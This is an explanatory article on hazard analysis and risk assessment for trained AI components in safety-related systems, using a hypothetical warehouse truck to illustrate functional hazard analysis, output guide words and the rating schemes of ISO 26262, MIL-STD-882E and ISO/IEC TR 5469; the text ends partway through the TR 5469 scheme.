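# Hazard analysis and risk assessment for AI components in safety-related systems

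## What hazard analysis does, and what changes when a component learns from data

In hazard analysis, engineers work out how a system could hurt people before any accident has happened. In risk assessment, they judge how bad and how likely each possible harm would be, and use that to decide how much protection the system needs. Aircraft, cars, railways, chemical plants and medical devices all go through some version of both. Manufacturers now also want to put AI components into such systems, most often models trained on data, such as a neural network that finds people in camera images. The first steps of a hazard analysis hardly change for these components. The search for causes changes a good deal, because a trained model can be wrong even when no part has broken and no programmer has made a mistake. The checking at the end also changes a good deal, because engineers cannot check the model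 against a written specification.

### Harm, hazard, risk and safety function

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report that engineers usually cite as TR 5469, applies the definitions to AI. Harm means physical injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. That definition is broad enough to cover a blade or a toxic gas, but a narrower one works better for software. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on software with machine-learned parts, defines a hazard as a condition of the system that is necessary but not sufficient for an accident. In the chapter's example, a delivery robot drives too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians, which is a hazard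 even if the robot hits nobody.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Managers also use the word for any effect of uncertainty on their objectives, good or bad, a meaning that ISO/IEC record but set aside. Safety is the absence of intolerable risk, so a safe system can still have accidents. What counts as tolerable depends on the context and the current state of the art. A safety function brings equipment into a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event, so a function that prevents collisions does not protect against a battery fire.

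Take an automated warehouse truck, which is an assumption with round numbers and not a real product. It drives at 2 m/s and needs 3 m to stop. A camera at the front sends 10 frames a second to a neural network, which marks any person in the frame, and a detection triggers the brakes. The camera can pick up a person standing in the aisle from 13 m away. Braking has to begin before the distance shrinks to 3 m, which leaves 10 m of travel for the detection:

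(13 m − 3 m) ÷ 2 m/s = 5 s, and 5 s × 10 frames/s = 50 frames.

The harm would be an injured or crushed worker. The hazard is the truck moving towards a person it has not detected. This may last a tenth of a second or the full 5 seconds. It becomes a hazardous event when the truck comes within 3 m of the person without braking. The safety function is to detect the person and brake in time, and it involves the camera, controller and brakes as well as the network.

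### The usual order of work

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists eight steps in a functional safety assessment: hazard analysis, risk assessment, the development of mitigations, safety requirements, design, verification and validation, maintenance and monitoring, and certification with its documentation. For the truck, the engineers would start by listing what could go wrong, with "truck hits a person" near the top. They would then rate this hazard, which determines how much rigour the function requires later. From the rated hazard they would derive a requirement, for instance that the truck stops before it reaches anyone in its path. Once a design exists, they would look for everything in it that could violate this requirement, and finally they would gather evidence that the requirement is met.

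Sources differ on when to search for causes. The National Academies place it in the first step, while *Safety* makes it the second of four. In practice engineers come back to it, because most causes depend on the design, which does not exist when the work begins. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (Institution of Engineering and Technology, 2024) reproduces the life cycle of IEC 61508, in which hazard and risk analysis is phase 3 of 16, well before anyone builds anything. The possible harm at that point, a crushed foot, is the same whether a neural network or a light beam will detect the worker.

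Under IEC 61508, the preferred way to reduce a risk is inherently safe design, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for users. Keeping people out of the aisle or driving more slowly would be design measures. At 1 m/s, the truck would have at least 10 seconds instead of 5. The camera and its network are a protective device, so they come second in this order, and a warning sign comes third because it is information for users.

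Hazard analysis is different from making parts more reliable. *Safety* uses an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, a tank of flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve makes the tank safer even if the walls stay thin. A more accurate model helps in the same way as thicker walls, but data scientists who respond to every safety question with one haven't settled what the truck will do when the model is wrong.

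### Three kinds of cause

Safety engineers have long distinguished two kinds of failure. A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out or breaks unpredictably, for example when vibration loosens the camera's connector. Engineers can estimate how often this happens, and a second camera helps because the two are unlikely to fail at the same time. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design error, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures removes it. If a programmer enters the stopping distance in feet where the controller expects metres, every truck of that model has the fault, and a second controller running the same program fails together with the first. According to ISO/IEC, engineers worried mostly about random failures when safety functions consisted of hardware alone, and shifted their attention to systematic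 failures as software took over.

A third case matters most for AI. Suppose a worker kneels beside a pallet to pick up a dropped box, and the network does not detect her. The camera works, the code does what its programmers intended, and the training ran as planned, but the network is not good enough at detecting kneeling people. The car industry calls such a limit a functional insufficiency. It calls the situation that turns the limit into an output error a triggering condition, which here is the kneeling worker. Without a triggering condition, the insufficiency does no damage but also stays hidden. If nobody in the warehouse kneels, the truck can run for months without anyone noticing the problem.

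ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), the specification ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in cars, treats malfunctions and insufficiencies separately. For malfunctions it extends the older car standard ISO 26262, and for insufficiencies it extends ISO 21448, which the industry created to address them. ISO's summary of the scope lists three sources of dangerous behaviour: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors.

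Insufficiencies can fairly be classed as systematic failures, but keeping them as a third category is useful because it changes what engineers look for. A network that misses a kneeling worker every time fails deterministically, and only a design change can fix it, so it meets the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure. TR 5469 leans towards this classification and extends the catalogue of measures against systematic failures to cover AI. However, engineers looking for systematic faults ask who made a mistake and where, and an insufficiency may not involve a mistake. It is more productive to ask which situations the function cannot handle.

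### How a supervised model comes about

The truck's network is trained by supervised learning, which means it learns from examples with known answers. Suppose the developers collect 100,000 images from warehouses, and annotators draw a box around every person and give each box a class label. The network is a long formula that uses millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn pixel values into boxes with confidence scores. The parameters usually start out random, so the initial output is useless.

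Training adjusts them. A program runs a batch of images through the network, compares the output with the labels and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. It then calculates for every parameter which small change would lower the loss, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. Over many passes it pushes down the average loss

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ; θ) the output of the network with parameters θ, ℓ the loss on that one image, and N the number of images.

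A network can have a low average error and still fail in rare, dangerous situations. If 100 of the 100,000 images show a kneeling worker, a network that fails on all of them loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The National Academies note that statistical learning tends to improve performance on common cases by allowing worse performance on rare ones. Developers can counter this by giving errors in dangerous situations more weight in the loss, but they first need the hazard analysis to identify those situations.

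The developers hold back some of their images as a validation set and check the network against it during training. A network with millions of parameters can overfit, meaning that it comes to reproduce the peculiarities of its training images while getting worse on new ones, so developers commonly stop training once the error on the validation set no longer falls. They also use this set to choose between versions of the network. They keep a further portion, the test set, untouched until the end and use it to estimate how well the finished network performs on images it has never processed. That estimate holds only for images of the same kind as the test images, and only if the two sets are independent. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an edition identical to TR 5469, mentions having separate teams or even separate organisations do the testing as one way to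 ensure this independence.

Data scientists and safety engineers mean different things by "validation", which causes misunderstandings when they work together. For data scientists, it is a step in training that checks whether the model is still improving. Safety engineers use it to mean the check that the system serves its safety purpose, and a model that passes the first check can still be far from ready for the second. They distinguish validation from verification, which checks that a component meets its specification.

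### No specification to review against

With conventional software, a reviewer can start from a requirement, such as "cut the drive motor when the bumper switch closes", and read the lines of code that carry it out. She can also trace an odd behaviour back to the line responsible. She cannot trace the behaviour of the truck's network this way. The program that runs the network is ordinary code, and the Bureau of Indian Standards edition compares a model without its parameters to a software library or a compiler, which existing methods can handle. But whether a kneeling worker counts as a person depends on the network's millions of parameters, and a reviewer cannot find the relevant ones by reading them.

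The training data and the loss function together take the place of the specification, and what they specify is always incomplete. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with 256 brightness levels per colour can take 256^3,000,000 forms, a number with more than seven million digits. Most of those images are noise, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to collect. Developers have to assume that the network will give a similar answer for images that fall between two training images with similar answers, and the National Academies warn that some learning algorithms have trouble doing this. Developers also cannot simply write the missing specification by hand, because it is unclear how to state in terms of pixels that an image contains a car.

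Two more practices from conventional software safety stop working. Engineers normally give each risk its own countermeasure, keep the countermeasures from interfering with each other, and test them separately. If the truck's developers add 5,000 images of kneeling workers to the training data, they change the same parameters that detect standing workers, so reducing one risk can increase another, and they have to test everything again. Test coverage also becomes less informative. The structure of ordinary code roughly follows the structure of the problem, so a test that exercises every branch exercises something meaningful. In a typical network, nearly every image goes through the same arithmetic, so a single picture of an empty aisle would cover most of the network without testing whether it detects workers.

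Conventional specifications can be incomplete too. The Institution of Engineering and Technology gives the example of a seemingly unambiguous rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light, which does not allow for a broken light or a police officer waving the driver through. A conventional system whose specification omits these cases will also behave unexpectedly, but its engineers can trace the behaviour to the sentence that was too narrow and correct it. Some learned models are also simple enough to inspect. Engineers can check that a small linear function makes physical sense after training, and then treat it like any other formula. More complex models, such as neural networks that interpret images, cannot be checked this way. The National Academies conclude that verification of large networks has to rely on testing, because formal proofs do not scale to them.

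### Where the AI sits

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. In the first, the AI component carries out the safety function itself, as the truck's network does when it triggers the brakes. In the second, AI controls the equipment and a conventional safety function guards it. For example, an AI planner might pick the truck's route and speed, while a laser scanner stops the truck by a fixed rule whenever any object comes too close. In the third, engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function, for instance by having it propose test scenes. (ISO/IEC divide these uses further into usage levels, from A1 for AI that can make automated decisions in a safety-relevant system down to D for AI with no influence on the safety function.) A design tool never acts on the truck, and its mistakes reach the truck only through a design that people have had the chance to check. Whether to trust such tools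 is a separate question that is not covered here.

The arrangement with the laser scanner is mostly easy to analyse, because engineers can apply established methods to the scanner. They still need to consider the planner. If it often takes short cuts through busy aisles, the scanner has to stop the truck more often, and every stop is another occasion on which the scanner can fail. The Institution of Engineering and Technology notes this effect and advises engineers to consider both the source of an AI failure and its impact on a hazard, unless they can show that the AI cannot affect human safety under any conditions.

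### The standards and who uses them

- IEC 61508 is the basic standard for functional safety in all industries, and railways, process plants and machine builders have their own standards on the same principles.
- ISO 26262 does the same job for road vehicles and deals with malfunctions of their electrical and electronic systems.
- ISO 21448, also for road vehicles, deals with insufficiencies in functions that depend on sensors and algorithms to interpret the surroundings, such as automatic emergency braking.
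- ISO/PAS 8800 extends the two previous standards to AI in series-production road vehicles.
- ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes properties, risks and methods for AI in safety functions in any industry.
- MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety*, is the practice the American armed forces require in the development of their systems.
- SAE ARP4761A guides the safety assessment of civil aircraft and their equipment.

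Designers of machinery such as a warehouse truck commonly use IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1, but the established standards give them little guidance on the network. According to TR 5469, the mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. The Institution of Engineering and Technology found in 2024 that there was no generally agreed body of knowledge on what would be sufficient to assure the safety of AI. ISO and IEC are now turning TR 5469 into requirements, numbered TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for the first part, lists the same three uses of AI. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

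## Functional hazard analysis: finding the dangerous ways an AI function can fail

In functional hazard analysis (FHA), which aircraft engineers call functional hazard assessment, analysts start from what a system has to do and work out what would happen to people if it failed to do it or did it wrongly. They record each dangerous way a function can fail as a row in a table. *Scoping, tailoring, and abstraction refinement in the hazard assessment process* (Graydon, Neogi and McCormick, 2024) describes hazard analysis in general as a "guided human enumeration", in which people go through a system piece by piece and ask what-if questions. The table therefore contains only what somebody thought to ask about, so most of the method consists of ways to prompt people to ask more questions.

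### From a function to a recorded hazard

The analysts begin by listing the system's functions. For the warehouse truck, these might be to follow a route, carry a load, detect people in the way, stop, and warn people nearby. Each entry should describe the job without naming the technology that does it, as in "Detect any person in the truck's path early enough for the truck to stop." If the entry instead reads "The neural network classifies camera images," analysts will think of broken cameras and crashed software, and may never consider a network that overlooks a worker while everything runs normally. Neutral wording also still applies if the design changes, such as from a camera to a laser scanner.

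The analysts then apply guide words, which are short prompts such as "no", "more" or "late", to each function. For example, applying "no" to detection gives the deviation "the truck does not detect a person". For each deviation, the analysts write down what would happen to people in each of the truck's operating situations, such as driving down an aisle, turning a corner, reversing into a loading bay or standing at the charger.

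In aviation the situations are flight phases. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) defines eight, from standing at the gate to landing. The report, which the US aviation regulator sponsored, covers a hypothetical system in which neural networks help steer an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. If a failure's severity differs between phases, the analysts give it a separate row for each phase.

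Each row in their worksheet lists an identifier, the function, how it fails, the flight phase, the effect on the aircraft and everyone aboard, the severity with a justification, the minimum rigour of development, and the planned means of verification. The description of the effect must account for whether the crew would notice the failure and what they could do about it. Whether a failure can be detected matters a great deal for AI. If the truck's network stops sending output, a simple timer in the controller can detect this and apply the brakes. If the network keeps wrongly reporting an empty aisle, the timer will not trigger. Paul and colleagues therefore examine both loss and undetected malfunction for every function.

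### Guide words for the output of an AI component

Guide words come from HAZOP, a method engineers devised for chemical plants in the early 1970s. A team combines an item, a parameter and a guide word, for instance a valve, its flow and "too much", then looks for causes, consequences and safeguards. But a network that detects people has no flow or pressure. According to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), HAZOP does not seem applicable to vehicles without modification, because the standard contains no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) notes that no systematic method exists for adapting guide words to a new field, and that a list can be too long or too short to be useful.

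One workable approach is to treat the AI component as a source of information and apply the guide words to its output. SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for computer-based systems, already deals with the flow of information between components. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) adapts its guide words to whatever a robot does for a person, including sensing and decision-making as well as movement. For the detection of people, a set of guide words could look like this:

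| Guide word | Output error | Example from the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| No | Missed object | A worker stands in the aisle and the network reports nobody |
| As well as | False alarm | The network reports a person where a sheet of plastic film hangs from a rack |
| Other than (what) | Wrong class | The network reports a kneeling worker as a pallet |
| Other than (where) | Wrong position | The network places a worker in the next aisle, although she is in the truck's path |
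| Late | Late output | The network reports a worker when the truck can no longer stop in time |
| No change | Frozen output | The controller receives the same picture of an empty aisle again and again |
| More | High confidence in a wrong answer | The network reports the kneeling worker as a pallet with a score of 0.97 |

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) uses a shorter list for pedestrian detection: false negatives, false positives and deviations in position. Other tasks need different lists. The networks in the runway system output two numbers, the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its nose, which can be too high, too low, out of date or absent. Errors such as missing an object or confusing two classes do not apply to these networks.

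Excessive confidence has its own row because designers often use the confidence score as a safeguard. Suppose the truck slows down whenever the network reports an object with a score between 0.3 and 0.7. It would slow for a blurred figure that scores 0.5, but not for the kneeling worker in the last row of the table, because the network reports her as a pallet with a score above 0.7.

### Three rows for the truck

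Two details have to be added to the truck before the analysts can fill in the table. Assume that, of the 3 m it needs to stop, it covers the first 2 m while the controller and the brakes respond, and that it then comes to a halt within 1 m. Its deceleration in that last metre is

(2 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 1 m) = 2 m/s²,

or about a fifth of gravity, which can be enough to slide cartons off a loosely stacked pallet. Assume also that workers sometimes step out from behind a rack only 4 m ahead of the truck.

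| Failure of the detection function | Situation | Effect | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed person | The truck drives down an aisle towards a worker | The truck hits her at 2 m/s without braking | The truck moves towards a person it has not detected |
| False alarm | The truck drives at 2 m/s with a loosely stacked pallet, and a worker walks beside it | The truck brakes hard and cartons fall on the worker | The truck brakes hard with an unstable load close to people |
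| Detection 0.8 s late | A worker steps out 4 m ahead | The truck hits her at about 1.5 m/s | The truck moves towards a person with too little distance left to stop |

The speed in the third row follows from the assumptions. In 0.8 s the truck travels 1.6 m, so the order to brake comes when the worker is 2.4 m away. The truck uses up 2 m of this before the brakes take hold and has 0.4 m left to slow down:

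√(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.4) = √2.4 ≈ 1.5 m/s.

The same delay would have done no harm if the worker had been standing in the open aisle 13 m away. The order to brake would have come at 11.4 m, and the truck would have stopped more than 8 m short of her. At the rack, the network has (4 m − 3 m) ÷ 2 m/s = 0.5 s, or 5 frames, compared with 50 in the open aisle. Analysts cannot tell whether a requirement such as "detect every person within one second" is strict enough until they have written down where people can appear.

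Stopping is safe for an empty truck with nobody behind it, but not for a loaded one. Designers easily forget the second row because they think of stopping as the safe response. The first two rows also conflict. If the developers lower the score at which the network reports a person, it misses fewer workers, but the truck brakes for more sheets of plastic film. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* mentions filters that can ease this conflict by catching many false positives after the network has produced them, which lets developers accept more false positives in exchange for fewer misses.

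### How the situation decides the harm

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in two hazards of an emergency brake for cars, which uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians and runs only in a simulator. If the system misses a pedestrian, the likely harm is very severe, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, the harm is somewhat less severe, though possibly fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The warehouse truck has no driver, so its analysts cannot copy the judgement that a missed pedestrian is easier to control than a false alarm, even though the two functions sound nearly identical.

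An error may also be dangerous in one operating mode and irrelevant in another. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) covers a driverless vehicle for road works, and its table includes cases where the display shows the wrong operating mode. The entry for manual mode is "No Hazard" because only specially trained road workers use the vehicle. The entry for the safe halt is the same because the vehicle is standing still and only the operator in the vehicle ahead can change the mode. Both entries depend on facts outside the display, so if the road authority later lets untrained staff drive the vehicle, somebody has to reassess the entry for manual mode.

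How long an error lasts can matter as much as where it happens. In an example in *The missing link* (2021), an automated car approaches a stopped car at about 11 m/s. The shortest gap in braking that leads to a crash is 0.48 s, or five frames. The tracking software retains the stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so the detector has to miss it at least 14 times before the gap becomes dangerous. An FHA row with only "missed object" in it would not distinguish one missed frame from 14. The row should include how long the miss lasts, or analysts will overestimate the danger of a brief miss and have trouble turning the row into a requirement.

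Two aircraft systems with similar components can receive very different ratings. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) describes a system that uses a camera and a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, and then alerts the crew. The FHA rates both loss and malfunction of this alert as minor, because the pilots watch for the signs themselves and the alert is only a backup. Paul and colleagues rate the failure of their runway system as catastrophic, with or without a human who can override it, because its output steers the aircraft. They chose the highest criticality partly to get a demanding test case, so the gap between the ratings is not an exact measure of the difference in severity, but the comparison still shows that an image-recognition network can't be rated without knowing what the rest of the system does with its output.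 Pai also leaves out the automatic braking that the same sign detector can trigger, and the minor rating would need to be reassessed if braking were included.

### A package-delivering robot system

*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) applies FHA to an invented system for the US Navy. Two pickup trucks carry two robots part of the way. The robots walk the rest and hand their packages to the same person at the same time. The packages are dangerous and valuable, so a delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophe. A mission planner chooses the robots and their routes.

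The authors list four key functions of the robots:

- Navigation follows satellite waypoints at first, and a neural network takes over close to the recipient.
- Sensor data collection supplies that network with colour and infrared images.
- Image recognition identifies the recipient from a side profile. The developers train it largely on artificial images with artificial backgrounds.
- Timing synchronisation makes both robots arrive together. A network learns this by trial and error and keeps adjusting while the robots walk.

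The timing function can fail dangerously even when every part is working. The two robots may take different routes to avoid bad weather. If one arrives late, the recipient will already have left with the first package, and the second robot may give its package to somebody else. This hazard was found because the list of functions included the joint arrival. A list that covered only walking and recognising faces would probably not have revealed it.

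They added three columns to the usual FHA table, in line with three recommendations. In the first, analysts record whether the function counts as AI under the authors' scoring test, and which algorithm the developers plan to use. In the second, analysts justify the need for AI and explain whether conventional code could do the job. In the third, they justify the function's autonomy and say whether a person or a conventional device could check the output. If neither can, they document the algorithm's weaknesses and the origin of its training data.

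Developers use these columns to justify using AI at all, after using the earlier columns to find hazards. For the warehouse truck, they would have to explain in the second column why a laser scanner that stops the truck for every object is not enough. They might answer that the truck has to pass close to parked pallets but keep its distance from people. A reviewer can examine that reason and may well suggest moving the pallets further back.

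### Vans in a depot

Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026), in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, analysed a depot system in which delivery vans move without drivers between washing, charging and loading stations. Sensors in the building track vans and people, and a central computer sends each van a path ten times a second. Each van also has its own radar and camera to detect nearby obstacles.

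The authors applied four guide words to each functional requirement: "loss of function", "more than intended", "less than intended" and "intermittent". This gave them eight causes of a hazardous event, which in all eight cases is a collision with a pedestrian:

- loss of the van's own obstacle detection
- loss of braking
- unintended acceleration
- loss of the radio link
- an intermittent radio link, so that new paths arrive late
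- loss of the building's sensing
- a faulty prediction, which leads to a wrong path
- an emergency stop that does not work

They then assessed these events in two speed ranges, below 10 mph (16 km/h) and from 10 to 25 mph (16 to 40 km/h), and in two traffic situations, with and without restrictions on where people may walk. From the results they derived six safety goals and rated each on the car industry's scale, which runs from A to D, with "QM" below A for functions that need only ordinary quality management. At low speed with restricted access, no goal is rated above A. At high speed where people can walk anywhere, the goals for limiting speed and acceleration, for the building's sensing and for the emergency stop reach C. Based on these separate ratings, they recommend starting with slow vans in closed areas.

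The list of hazards is less convincing for the AI parts. Five of the eight entries describe a complete loss, and none clearly comes from "less than intended". Yet a trained detector usually fails by detecting less than it should, for instance when it detects every upright worker but misses one who is crouching. The entry for the building's sensing describes infrastructure that is "blind to obstacles", and analysts who look for total blindness may not think of a single missed person. The list also has no entry for a false alarm, although human-driven service vehicles use the same depot and could hit a van that stops for no reason.

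Some of the numbers also need correction. The authors limit the system to 15 mph but base their most severe ratings on an impact at 25 mph. They let a van drive for up to 3 seconds without contact with the building because they calculate that it covers 10 m in that time at 15 mph. It actually covers about 20 m, which is twice the range of its sensors. They also give the van's obstacle detection a lower rating because the automatic emergency brake offers some protection, but that brake acts on a signal from the obstacle detection, so it cannot help when the detection has failed. These mistakes are not specific to AI, and a second reader checking the arithmetic would have caught the wrong distance.

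### Does the method itself have to change?

Nagy and colleagues report finding no gaps in how FHA identifies which functions matter for safety. They reason that the severity of a failure and a function's degree of control over the system are the same whether or not the function contains AI. Their conclusion sounds less certain, since they write both that AI functions need different treatment and that the current process remains valid with three more columns. These statements are consistent if "different" refers to the later analysis of causes and the justification of AI, and "valid" refers to the first rating.

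Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center take the opposite position in *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, which concerns aircraft that take over tasks from pilots. They argue that FHA has to cover hazards that arise when nothing has failed, from disturbances and from interactions between people, machines and surroundings. Severity also becomes harder to fix in advance, because losing an unmanned aircraft has different consequences over a city than over open country. Engineers used to count a failure to recognise dangerous weather as human error and deal with it through pilot training, but once the aircraft has to recognise the weather, they have to deal with it in the design.

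The runway system provides a test of the first claim. At the system level, Paul and colleagues list the loss of lateral steering and incorrect lateral steering. One level down, they list lost correction data and misleading correction data. These four hazards could also describe a system that steers by radio beam. Only two other rows involve the neural network. In one, the network outputs wrong values because of noise or distortion that was absent from its training data. In the other, a filter rejects unfamiliar images and the network outputs nothing. The first failure causes misleading data and the second causes lost data, so the network adds causes but no new hazards. This supports Nagy and colleagues, although the evidence comes from two systems that nobody has built, and Paul and colleagues warn that their list is not exhaustive.

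The claim assumes that the list of functions is complete. A human truck driver slows down before a blind corner, steers around spilled oil and stops when somebody shouts. Engineers never listed these as functions of the truck, because the driver performed them. Once the truck has no driver, they must be added to the list, or no guide word will be applied to them. Mbaye and colleagues are right about this part, and their point about weather is the same. They also observe that the civil aviation guideline, ARP4761A, gives little detail on how to identify functions, and that the result often varies with the expert who does it.

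Their remedy is less well supported. They propose using software to search accident reports for hazards, describing the functions in a formal modelling language, and simulating many scenarios. They present this as a concept and do not compare it in a trial with an ordinary FHA of the same aircraft. They concede that simulations take a lot of effort to set up and still reflect the analyst's assumptions.

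Graydon and colleagues, also at NASA, offer a way to reconcile the two positions by treating the aviation procedure as one version of FHA, which its users have tailored to conventional aircraft. Analysts can change its scope, its level of detail, the order in which they examine the system, and the prompts, and others have already applied FHA to the operating concept of an unmanned aircraft. On this account, much of what Mbaye and colleagues ask for is part of doing an FHA properly on something new. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) similarly considers hazard analysis workable for machine learning "with minor modifications", but it criticises the fixed system boundaries within which analysts usually work.

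The core of the table can therefore stay as it is, and the extra effort should go into the lists of functions and situations. For the warehouse truck, an analyst could ride along with human drivers for a few shifts and note everything they do apart from steering and lifting. That would probably turn up more missing rows than a new notation would.

### When a rating of "QM" hides a hazard

An FHA or HARA can also go wrong if analysts find a hazard but rate it low and then drop the component from all further safety work. In the car industry, this can happen to components rated QM. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) that such components can still create hazards through insufficient performance.

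Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. An AI-based perception system checks whether the car is on a suitable road. Suppose the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, and the system places it on the motorway. The car offers the feature and the driver accepts. Although nothing has broken, the car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

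The authors rate this event under two standards. ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, combines severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well people can avert the harm). The authors choose the middle of three levels for severity, the second lowest of four for exposure and the middle of three for controllability. The standard's table rates this combination QM, so the event drops out of that procedure. Under ISO 21448, which covers insufficiencies, they keep the same severity and controllability ratings and do not use exposure at this step. Because both ratings are above zero, the standard requires an assessment of the residual risk.

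This shows that a QM rating is no reason to skip the analysis of insufficiencies, but it does not show that the hands-off feature is dangerous. The authors assume that the residual risk exceeds the acceptable level, and they give no figure for how often the perception system confuses the two roads. The ratings are also their own judgement, and the one for controllability looks too favourable. They write that drivers may not know the conditions under which the feature is safe, which weakens the assumption that a driver will step in. If the analysts therefore rate the event as difficult to control, the same table gives an A instead of QM. The example might then be evidence of a generous rating more than of a weakness in the QM category.

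The perception system in this example decides whether another function may operate. Analysts easily overlook this role, which involves neither steering nor braking. "Permit hands-off driving only on suitable roads" belongs on the FHA's list of functions. Applying the guide word "as well as" to it identifies a failure in which the system also permits hands-off driving on the road beside the motorway.

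## How the rating of a hazard sets the rigour demanded of an AI component

The rating analysts give a recorded hazard determines the level of rigour, meaning how much analysis and testing the developers must do on the function behind it. Three schemes matter for AI components. Under ISO 26262, analysts rate the hazardous situation. Under MIL-STD-882E, they combine the severity of the harm with the software's control over the machine. Under TR 5469, they consider where the AI is used and how well existing methods fit it. The three schemes give rather different results for the missed-person row, in which the truck hits a worker in the aisle at 2 m/s.

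### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 rates a hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries the victim may not survive. Exposure runs from E1, for situations that hardly ever arise, to E4, for situations that take up more than 10% of operating time. Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of the people involved could avert the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could. Engineers remember the standard's table as a sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives the highest rating, D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A and anything lower gives QM.

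The standard covers road vehicles, so it does not apply to a warehouse truck, but its rating method works the same way for one. Assume that the loaded truck can crush a worker against a rack (S3), that people walk in the aisles for a quarter of its running time (E4), and that a worker with her back to it cannot get away (C3). The ratings add up to 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives D.

If the truck gets a warning tone, and 95% of workers hear it and step aside in time, controllability improves to C2 and the rating drops to C. If the warehouse also allows people in the aisles for only 5% of the running time, exposure falls to E3 and the rating to B. The network hasn't changed and still misses the same people. The B rating holds only as long as the warehouse enforces the aisle rule.

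### Severity and degree of control

The Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E has separate procedures for assessing hardware and software hazards. For hardware, analysts combine a severity category with a probability level from "frequent" to "improbable". For software, they combine severity with a software control category, which describes how much the software can do before a person or another system can intervene.

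Severity has four categories. A hazard is catastrophic if it could cause death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. A marginal hazard could cost somebody a working day, and a negligible one could not. The two ratings together give an index from 1 to 5, and 1 demands the most work:

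| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of safe detection and intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent mechanisms to step in, or displays information on which an operator has to act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
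| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system has to complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | Informs an operator, who does not have to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that matters for safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

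At index 4, developers carry out safety-specific tests. At index 3, they test in depth and also analyse the requirements and the architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code. Index 5 requires none of this work.

The truck can kill a worker, so the hazard is catastrophic. Only the network detects people, which puts it in category 1 and gives index 1. The warning tone and the rule about the aisles lowered the rating under the car standard from D to B, but they don't change the index, which depends on neither exposure nor the worker's chance to escape. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the military standard for giving little detail on which countermeasures go with which level of risk, and proposes using the car standard alongside it.

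### Usage level and technology class

TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, has a scheme designed for AI. Its first axis is the usage level:

- A1 and A2 cover AI that runs in a safety-relevant system. At A1 it can make automated decisions. At A2 it cannot, for instance because it only performs diagnostics.
- B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only during development, with the same distinction.
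- C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, such as a route planner that makes a laser scanner stop the truck more often.
- D covers AI that cannot affect the safety function, because the designers have separated the two sufficiently.

The second axis is the technology class. Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs additional requirements and methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III technology, no known method would reduce the risk sufficiently.

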